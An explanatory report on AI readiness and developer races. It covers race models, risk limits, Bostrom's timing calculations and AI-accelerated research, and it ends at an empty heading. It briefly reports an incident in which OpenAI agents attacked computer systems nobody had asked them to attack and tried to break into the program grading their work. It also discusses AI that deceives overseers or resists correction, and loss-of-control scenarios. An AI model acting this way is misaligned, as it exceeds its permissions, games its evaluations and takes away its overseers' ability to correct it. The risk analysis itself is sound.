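# Can humanity be ready for advanced AI, and does a race among developers make readiness impossible?

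## The argument that the world cannot prepare in time

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, including AI research itself. Writers often call a system at the lower end of that range artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for one far beyond any human. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the pooled estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that forecasts have since moved much closer, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few believing it is already here. According to Allen (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, the leading companies' unreleased models had not yet passed human intellect in virtually every field as of late November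 2026.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four big ones: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk-led SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They compete for customers and investors, and the US government wants them to stay ahead of China.

Discussion of what could go wrong centres on three kinds of danger, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts by cause. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended and they cannot correct it. Misuse means that people use a working system to do harm, for instance to write malware or design a pathogen. The third danger is social and economic disruption. Even without a rogue system or a malicious user, widespread use of AI could put very many people out of work, concentrate power in a few hands, or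 fill public debate with convincing falsehoods.

Readiness means having the technical, organisational and social safeguards needed to build, release and govern AI of a given capability at a tolerable risk. Several of the people closest to the technology doubt that the world has these safeguards. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power of advanced AI. Allen reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Grey and Segerie report that when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded developers in summer 2025 on their plans for existential dangers, none got better than a D.

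According to this argument, the world is not ready for advanced AI today, and rivalry among developers will keep it from ever catching up.

### The argument in five steps

1. Advanced AI is dangerous if the world has not prepared for it.
2. Preparation takes time.
3. Rivals can overtake a developer that takes the time.
4. So each developer moves before it is ready.
5. So the world will not be ready when advanced AI arrives.

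*A Race to Extinction*, a Harvard International Review article from about 2023, had already made most of this argument. It argued that faster AI progress leaves researchers less time to learn to control AI, and that fear of losing a race tempts companies and governments to cut corners.

Support for premise 1 is uneven. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, but the record is thin for the worst outcomes, where *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists capability evaluations and expert assessments as the main evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that the evidence varies considerably between risks. Waiting cannot settle the matter, because an existential catastrophe would leave no one able to learn from it. A smaller event moved some people in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack,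 including Hugging Face's, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was slight, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic harm.

Premise 2 looks obvious because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. But extra time helps only if developers can use it to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since that year's models could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend) to studying human psychology on bacteria. He considers current models far more valuable for this research, and believes that spending an extra year or two on them could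 greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the problem is worse than the premise suggests, because some preparation cannot start until dangerous systems nearly exist, which is also when developers are most tempted to press on.

How much a developer loses by waiting (premise 3) depends on its lead. Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese ones; if they slow more than that, projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers that story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This doubt is serious, but it applies only to the race between states. American companies are clearly racing each other. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for possibly record-breaking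 stock market listings, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), although OpenAI had postponed its listing while it worked on safety.

Premise 4 follows only if falling behind looks worse than the added danger, and it may well look worse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. But companies do sometimes wait. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule in autumn 2026 and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, a small but not negligible delay.

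The last step of the argument moves from developers to the world. It can hold even if some developers are careful, because where many parties can each take a dangerous action alone, the least cautious of them decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The step would fail if there were a common rule, meaning a limit that binds all competing developers at once, and it might fail if safety knowledge spread. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of a warhead. Rendall and colleagues think the same logic holds for methods of aligning a superintelligence.

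The following sections test each step of the argument. *What being ready would mean* covers premise 1 and the meaning of "ready" in step 5, and *Whether safety work can keep pace with capability* covers premise 2. *Why rivals take fewer precautions* applies formal models to premises 3 and 4, and *When competitors slow down by their own choice* examines when premise 4 might fail. The report then presents evidence on premises 3 and 4 from simulated races and from the conduct of AI companies. *Proposals for buying time* covers the move from premise 4 to step 5.

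### A strong conclusion and a weak one

People draw two different conclusions from these steps, often without saying which. The strong conclusion is that a race among developers makes it impossible to be ready in time, or so unlikely that planning for it is pointless. The weak conclusion is that a race makes readiness less likely and more expensive.

The strong and weak conclusions call for different evidence. A single workable path to readiness under competition would refute the strong one. The weak one could still be true however many such paths exist. Assessing it requires a comparison with a world that has no race, which is difficult because that world has dangers of its own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A lone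 developer might be more careful, but it would have nobody to check it.

The five steps support only the weak conclusion. Premise 3 is only that a developer *can* lose its place, and a developer may still judge that risk worth taking. To prove that readiness is impossible, one would have to show that developers will always give in to the pressure and that no common rule is attainable. Few participants in the debate go that far. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sharply criticizes Amodei but agrees with him that commercial racing makes the dangers worse. Karpf calls the status quo a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, yet insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what markets reward. Amodei regards the belief that doom is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling. It can be self-fulfilling because a developer convinced that everyone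 else will rush has one more reason to do the same.

### Concepts from economics and statistics

Premise 4 is essentially a claim about a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. If the front rows stand up at a seated concert, the people behind them must stand to see, and soon everyone is standing, less comfortable and with the same view as before. Standing is the equilibrium because anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage, even though everyone would be happier if all sat. This can happen without anyone being selfish or foolish, and one person can't fix it by sitting down. An usher can fix it by making everyone sit, and a common rule would play the same role among AI developers.

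An *externality* is a harm or benefit of one party's action that falls on others, and that the party therefore ignores when deciding what to do. A driver who speeds through a residential street gets home two minutes sooner and bears some of the danger, but much of it falls on children on the pavement, who gain nothing. With AI, the *hazard externality* is the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others. Its size is debatable, because a company whose own model caused a disaster would suffer as well, and the larger its share of the harm, the more self-interested reason it already has to be careful.

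The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose someone has to cross an icy car park. Running takes one minute, with a 10% chance of a fall. Walking takes four minutes, and if care reduces the hazard rate to 1% a minute, the total chance of a fall is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, so walking is safer. But if care only reduces the rate to 5% a minute, the total is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and running is safer. The same arithmetic applies to slowing AI development when it lengthens the time spent with powerful and poorly understood systems. Slowing then reduces the total risk only if it cuts the hazard rate by a larger factor than it lengthens the exposure, and only if the danger ends after that period, as it does once the person is off the ice.

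### How the argument took shape

Worry about technology races is older than AI. In the Franck Report of June 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists warned that dropping the atomic bomb on Japan without notice would set off a nuclear arms race. In the late 1950s American policymakers feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and built up their own missiles to close it. By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead all along. *A Race to Extinction* applies this lesson to AI, arguing that the mere belief that a rival is ahead can set off a race.

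Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race in 2013. In their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, competing teams choose how much precaution to give up for speed. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked developers in an open letter to pause their largest experiments.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay saying that AI capabilities must grow more slowly so that work on prevention can keep up. He cited the attack by OpenAI's agents and the faster progress in AI since the summer, as AI increasingly helped to build its successors. Within nine hours, according to Berkowitz, fellow company heads Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed him. Voluntary commitments at the White House followed on 29 September. On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls, and Hassabis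 endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen noted that the eleven weeks since Amodei's essay had brought no new laws and no real enforcement.

### The main camps

People who have thought about the argument disagree over what to do, mostly because they locate the trouble in different steps.

Those who want to *halt* development largely accept the steps of the argument and conclude that the race has to stop. US Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal, and some of the insiders in Allen's report want companies to stop training new models altogether. Such a ban would need monitoring that states might not accept, and Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

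A second camp, which includes Amodei and Altman, would *pace* development, slowing the growth of capability without necessarily stopping it. They accept most of the argument but think that rules can prevent premise 4 from leading to step 5. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that a full stop is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The camp's critics distrust its advocates. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", rules that favor large companies because startups cannot afford to comply. Karpf observes that Amodei is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

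Others respond to premise 3 by arguing that if somebody is going to be first, more careful developers should keep ahead of less careful ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to "cash in" part of it for safety work at the critical moment. This answers the argument if the leader does use its lead that way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. They also say China might not wait passively while a rival approached a decisive advantage. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, advises developers to "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

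The remaining camp expects societies to *adapt*, as they did to electricity or the car, and so disputes premise 1 or the deadline implied in premise 2. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The view rests mainly on how slowly everything around the technology changes. Even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes much, as Rendall and colleagues concede to the sceptics. This slowness protects best against economic disruption, which happens as people buy and use AI. It protects less against AI agents that break into other people's computers during a test, before anyone has bought the AI.

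## What being ready would mean, and whether it can be complete

In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI, where he led a team that studied how the company and society could prepare for AGI. As Meyer reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024), Brundage wrote on leaving that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" was ready, and neither was the outside world. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial.

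Brundage defined readiness for AGI as, roughly, being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI systems "safely, securely, and beneficially". Governing them takes legislatures, regulators and courts, so no company can be ready by itself. Readiness is also never complete, because the systems keep getting more capable. A company that handled its 2024 models safely might be unready for its 2026 ones.

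Brundage also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. A student who would fail an exam today may be on track to pass it in June. The five-step argument is about being on track, so even solid evidence that nobody is ready today cannot prove it. Brundage left largely open whether humanity is on track, though he thought the gaps were big enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

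In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of the leading AI companies, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage sees some progress in outside scrutiny of AI, from approximately nothing a decade ago to something now, with "a long way to go". He judges that AI still gets far less scrutiny than technologies that could kill far fewer people in one accident. This comparison is rough, since he had AI systems score the technologies and tells readers not to take the details too seriously. It still shows an uncomfortable pattern, in which scrutiny of a technology usually either grows slowly over decades or jumps after an accident has killed a lot of people.

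### Three parts of readiness and how to test them

Technical readiness means that developers understand a system well enough to predict how it will behave in use. They can test this by writing down their predictions before release and comparing them with what happens afterwards. Good laboratory results are not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which looked highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. A general-purpose agent's behaviour is probably harder to predict, because it has many jobs and the sepsis tool had only one.

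A company is ready if its safeguards work and it acts on what its tests reveal. Outsiders can check the safeguards if they have access to the company's non-public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and co-authors from dozens of organisations propose four "AI Assurance Levels", from a short audit of one system to continuous verification meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. A company would pass if auditors confirmed its claims at a level that suits how dangerous its models are. Auditors could also look for a release that the company delayed because of a bad test result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision in response to the results.

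A cruder test already exists in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, companies from three different continents. Anthropic did well partly because it is relatively open and has a relatively established safety framework, so a good grade is only weak evidence that a company's models are safe. A failing grade is stronger evidence that a company is not ready, because publishing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

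Whether a society is ready depends mostly on how quickly it can respond to new risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, works out a response and puts it into practice, then starts again as AI changes. The better a society is at this, the more resilient it is. Suppose a leading model can suddenly find security holes that no earlier model could. Hospitals, schools and power grids need to close theirs before attackers get a model just as good. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that attackers would wait a few months at most, because models that anyone can download follow closely behind the best ones. By that estimate, a country whose hospitals need two years to fix their computers is far from ready.

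### Why readiness cannot be complete

*Complete readiness* is the state in which people have foreseen and removed every serious danger of an advanced AI system before building it. There are several reasons to think that nobody can reach this state, or know that they have reached it.

A list of known dangers may be missing the most important one, and nobody can tell from the list whether it is complete. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the Mars Observer probe, which NASA spent years preparing and launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. Three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars, NASA lost contact with it. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew all the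 relevant physics, but they had no way to reproduce those eleven months on Earth.

AI also keeps changing while people prepare for it, so a list of its dangers that takes a year to compile describes the previous year's models. Yoshua Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had to update the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, before its next yearly edition.

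Some of the knowledge readiness requires comes only from working systems. Bostrom expects safety research to go at a moderate pace until AGI exists, because researchers won't yet have the systems that matter most. Once they have one, they can test it under controlled conditions, study how it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. Amodei had doubts about a pause in 2023 for much the same reason. If they are right, complete readiness is impossible by definition, because it requires people to know before a system exists what they can learn only afterwards.

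No technology has zero risk. People fly knowing that a few aircraft crash, and it would be foolish to wait for an aircraft that cannot crash.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) is the classic treatment of the general problem. It contrasts *anticipation*, predicting and preventing dangers, with *resilience*, coping with dangers that nobody predicted and learning from them. A city that builds a flood wall as high as the worst flood on record is anticipating. If it spends the money on rescue crews and a reserve fund instead, it will suffer more in such a flood but less in an earthquake. Wildavsky thought anticipation sensible where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it. In other cases, he argued, societies become safer mainly by trial and error, and a society that refuses to try anything until it is certain of the result gives up knowledge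 that would have made it safer.

*Sufficient readiness*, which allows for both strategies, means that the remaining risk is below a stated limit and people can notice and repair failures.

### When the first serious failure is also the last

People can learn by trial and error only if someone survives the errors. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, think no one would survive an error with superintelligence. They argue in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the book's website, that humanity usually needs a lot of trial and error to solve problems like making AI do what its operators intend, and that this problem leaves no room for error.

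According to this argument, developers test their safety methods on systems too weak to overpower anyone, but at some point they have to rely on the same methods with a system that could. That system will differ from everything they tested. If the methods fail, the system can prevent the developers from trying again, so the methods have to work the first time.

Developers can build in ways of correcting mistakes, but these can fail too. Yudkowsky's example is another spacecraft, the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander never received another message. An AI system that deceived its overseers would also be working to break the mechanism meant to correct it.

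Critics object that developers will have had a great deal of practice by then. Participants in a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong collected earlier versions of this objection. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may start to deceive before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study deception safely. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that nobody doubts developers will learn something; the question is whether they will learn enough.

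This is a disagreement about quantity, and historical stories can't settle it. They show that serious, well-prepared people can fail at a first attempt. Experience can even mislead them. France built the Maginot Line on the lessons of the First World War, and in 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to delay them for days. But first attempts also succeed. Viking 1 landed on a planet where no American craft had landed before, and it worked for six years. One commenter noted that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked very well.

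Another commenter offered a more useful view, borrowed from control theory, that a failure is unrecoverable when things go off course faster than anyone can notice and correct them. Whether the argument applies to a given danger therefore depends on how fast the damage spreads and whether the means of correction survive it.

It applies most clearly to loss of control over a system that can resist correction. It would also apply to an engineered pandemic that killed nearly everyone, and perhaps to a small group that used AI to seize power so firmly that nobody could remove it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) names three permanent outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. It says anyone who predicts one of these must explain every step towards it, including why intervention failed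 and why the survivors could not rebuild.

Fraud, most cyberattacks, lost jobs and floods of convincing falsehoods are different. They can ruin lives, but courts, engineers and voters can still respond, so society can still learn by trial and error.

Gradual loss of influence fits neither description well. People might hand decisions over to AI systems one at a time, with each step realistically reversible when taken, until so many institutions depended on the systems that people could no longer go back. Humanity would have had thousands of tries but no warning that something was going wrong.

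If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it is the worst case for Wildavsky's scheme. Resilience is no use after an unrecoverable failure, so people would have to rely on anticipation, which is least reliable for a kind of system that nobody has yet seen. Even correct predictions may not help. According to a LessWrong comment on Soviet nuclear engineering, at least two people had worked out in classified reports how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode in just the way one did in 1986. The authorities considered the technical fix too expensive and told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control system did not display the number operators needed to do so.

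### Resilience as a neglected defence

The case for resilience is strong for dangers that societies can survive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, nobody can rely for long on keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them, so everything those people might use the models to attack has to become harder to damage.

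Kapoor and Narayanan take their main example from computer security. The early internet let self-spreading programs called worms do billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds brought down some of the largest shopping sites. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report security holes, writing sturdier operating systems and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automatic tools for finding holes have been superhuman for years, in the sense that they work at a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.

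Biology offers similar opportunities, because someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biological material and track who obtains dangerous substances. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

The precedent is less comforting than it looks. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the upper hand for a while, and they estimate that AI may give defenders only months to catch up, instead of the years they had before. Governments have been slow to invest in resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a few AI companies may take a single order.

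Hardened hospitals also would not save anyone from a system that could outwit all of its opponents. They might slow it down, since secure computers are also harder for a runaway AI to take over. Kapoor and colleagues present resilience as one part of a broad portfolio that also includes alignment, and the case for resilience is most persuasive in that form.

### Sufficient readiness as a limit on risk

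Readiness was defined by a *tolerable* risk, and that word needs a number. Suppose a regulator allows a company to release a model only if the chance that it causes a catastrophe is at most 1%. If every release carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 50 releases at 1% each, the total is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. At 0.1% each, it is about 4.9%. To keep the total below 1%, each release would have to stay under about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

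So the limit must cover the whole series of releases from all developers combined. If four companies each make 50 releases with a 0.1% risk per release, the total risk is about 18%, even though each company's own total is under 5%.

Real risks may not be independent. If all 50 releases depend on the same unknown, such as whether a method of alignment works at all, then surviving the first few is good evidence that the rest are safe, and the total risk could be as low as 1%. The total also depends on whether the risk rises or falls from one release to the next. If it starts at 1% and halves with every release, the total stays below 2% however many follow. If it rises as models become more capable, the total will eventually exceed the limit, even if it began well below it.

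Aviation regulators already think in terms of whole series. When European and American authorities set a limit for failures in the systems of large airliners, they started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems and assumed that these systems could fail catastrophically in about a hundred ways. They then divided the allowance equally, limiting each type of failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

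The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident with core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If 400 reactors around the world each only just met it, there would be one such accident every 25 years on average.

An AI limit should presumably be much stricter than these if it covers unrecoverable catastrophes, because the world can still learn from an airliner crash or a damaged reactor core, terrible as they are. It would also be harder to show that an AI system meets the limit. Engineers can estimate an aircraft's risk from component tests and millions of hours in the air, but nobody will be able to launch a superintelligence thousands of times to test it. After *n* trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the risk per trial is below about 3/*n*, so showing a risk under 0.1% takes some 3,000 clean trials. When Bostrom models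 safety tests for AGI, he assumes that they can usually separate a clearly terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

Any figure a developer gives for catastrophic risk will therefore rest heavily on judgement, at least for now. It is still worth demanding, because other people can then dispute it and add it to other developers' figures.

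Comparing how fast AI capability and safety knowledge are growing does not show whether humanity is ready. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" as the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can prevent them from doing. They point out that control may still be adequate as the gap widens, if existing safeguards have margin to spare. The gap may also be unsafe already, even if it is not growing.

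### What waiting costs

A limit can also be too strict, because the world without advanced AI is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation and will die without it.

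In his simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* is below about 97%. The cut-off is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

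A 97% cut-off does not mean that launching at 96% would be wise, because waiting might bring the risk down. Bostrom's next model includes this. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI (2.5%), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), *p*₀ the initial risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

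or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The idea behind it is simple. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of people their lives, so waiting is worthwhile only while a year of safety work cuts the risk by roughly that much. Starting from a 20% risk of catastrophe, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| by 1% of its level | none | 20% |
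| by 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| by 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| by 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

In this model, the wait is short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and also when it is very slow, because there is little to gain by waiting. What counts as sufficient readiness ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on how much another year would improve safety.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom divides the wait into time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. He assumes that safety work progresses very rapidly for some weeks or months once researchers have the real system, then fairly fast for about a year, then with diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

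These results depend on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. He acknowledges that if those generations are included, even very long delays can be worth it, provided they lower the risk of extinction. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. In his preface to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

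They also depend on the assumption that ageing will remain incurable without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people could foresee ordinary medicine slowing age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

The interests of living people differ as well. Someone old or seriously ill gains from faster development, while a healthy child has decades of life to lose. The surgery analogy is weak here because a patient chooses whether to have an operation, while most people have no say in whether a company builds superintelligence.

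Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the inputs to Bostrom's model more than its calculations. They regard catastrophe as almost certain with present methods, and the best choice in the model is never to launch when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it.

Much therefore depends on how fast safety work can reduce the risk, especially in the first months after AGI exists. Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst of progress then, but its size is an assumption. The pause needed to take advantage of it would also come at an awkward time, when several companies may be within months of building the same system.

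## Whether safety work can keep pace with capability

Even if a developer has no rivals, its safety work might fall behind its models' capabilities. How likely this is depends on how fast AI is improving and how much people can speed up safety work.

### How fast capability is growing

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score among models that answer straight away rose by about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then.

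If that trend continued to mid-November 2026, the best model would have about 168 points, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The record is now 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. One model at the top of the interval does not prove that progress has sped up again, though a new acceleration would look like this at first.

The index is useful for comparing models but much less useful for judging how dangerous they are. Its units have no natural meaning, so nobody can say whether a 14-point gap separates a model that could cause minor harm from one that could cause a disaster. It also covers mainly tasks with clear answers, and it leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released.

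METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability more intuitively, by how long a human programmer would need for the tasks a model can complete. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 managed four-minute tasks in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks in February 2026. The task length used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These are software tasks, though, and a model that can complete them may still be very bad at other work that takes a person just as long.

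### AI that helps to build AI

Capability could grow even faster because AI now does much of the work of developing AI. Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing. This is a poor measure of speed, because an engineer who lets Claude write every line may still spend most of the day deciding what to build and checking the result. Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic's engineers were also producing about eight times as much code as before, but that the company thought this almost certainly overstated the true gain. In a survey, 130 employees estimated the gain at about fourfold, and Anthropic thought that was a little high too.

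A more direct measure is the share of research and development that Claude leads, meaning that it does most of the work while people supervise. Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It was below 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude studied how people and AI did them. Separate copies of Claude then rated how automated the tasks were. None of the tasks was fully autonomous. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and the ratings do not show how much faster the work went.

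The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

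Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, and competition is already making it harder to find out how much time is left. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. Faster researchers improve only the algorithms, so these must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C* matter equally, the speed of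 algorithmic progress is proportional to

*L*^½ × *C*^½.

With *C* unchanged, working two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that *C* has probably grown too, since a company whose researchers test more ideas has good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, limiting computing power for experiments would be a more effective way to slow AI down. The dispute matters less for whether safety work can keep up, because capability is growing quickly on either account.

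### What slows safety work

Some tasks have to be done in order. Researchers must find out how a model deceives people before they can design a test for it, and they need that test to tell whether a remedy works. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if half of a project cannot be sped up, the whole can never go more than twice as fast, however quickly people finish the rest. Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web reports that human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

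Other tasks need calendar time. The leak that probably destroyed Mars Observer took eleven months to build up. Similarly, a week of testing may miss a fault that appears only after an AI agent has worked for months in a real company. Defences against biological attack can take much longer. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators. He thinks AI simulations could replace some of the slow experiments, but only if regulators decide in advance what evidence they would accept.

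Some safety research cannot start until a sufficiently capable model exists, as both Bostrom and Amodei emphasise.

Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, often for good reason, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. But he also points out that within four years, AI models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading developers' code. He fears that even the governments now taking action are at least a year behind.

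### A worked illustration

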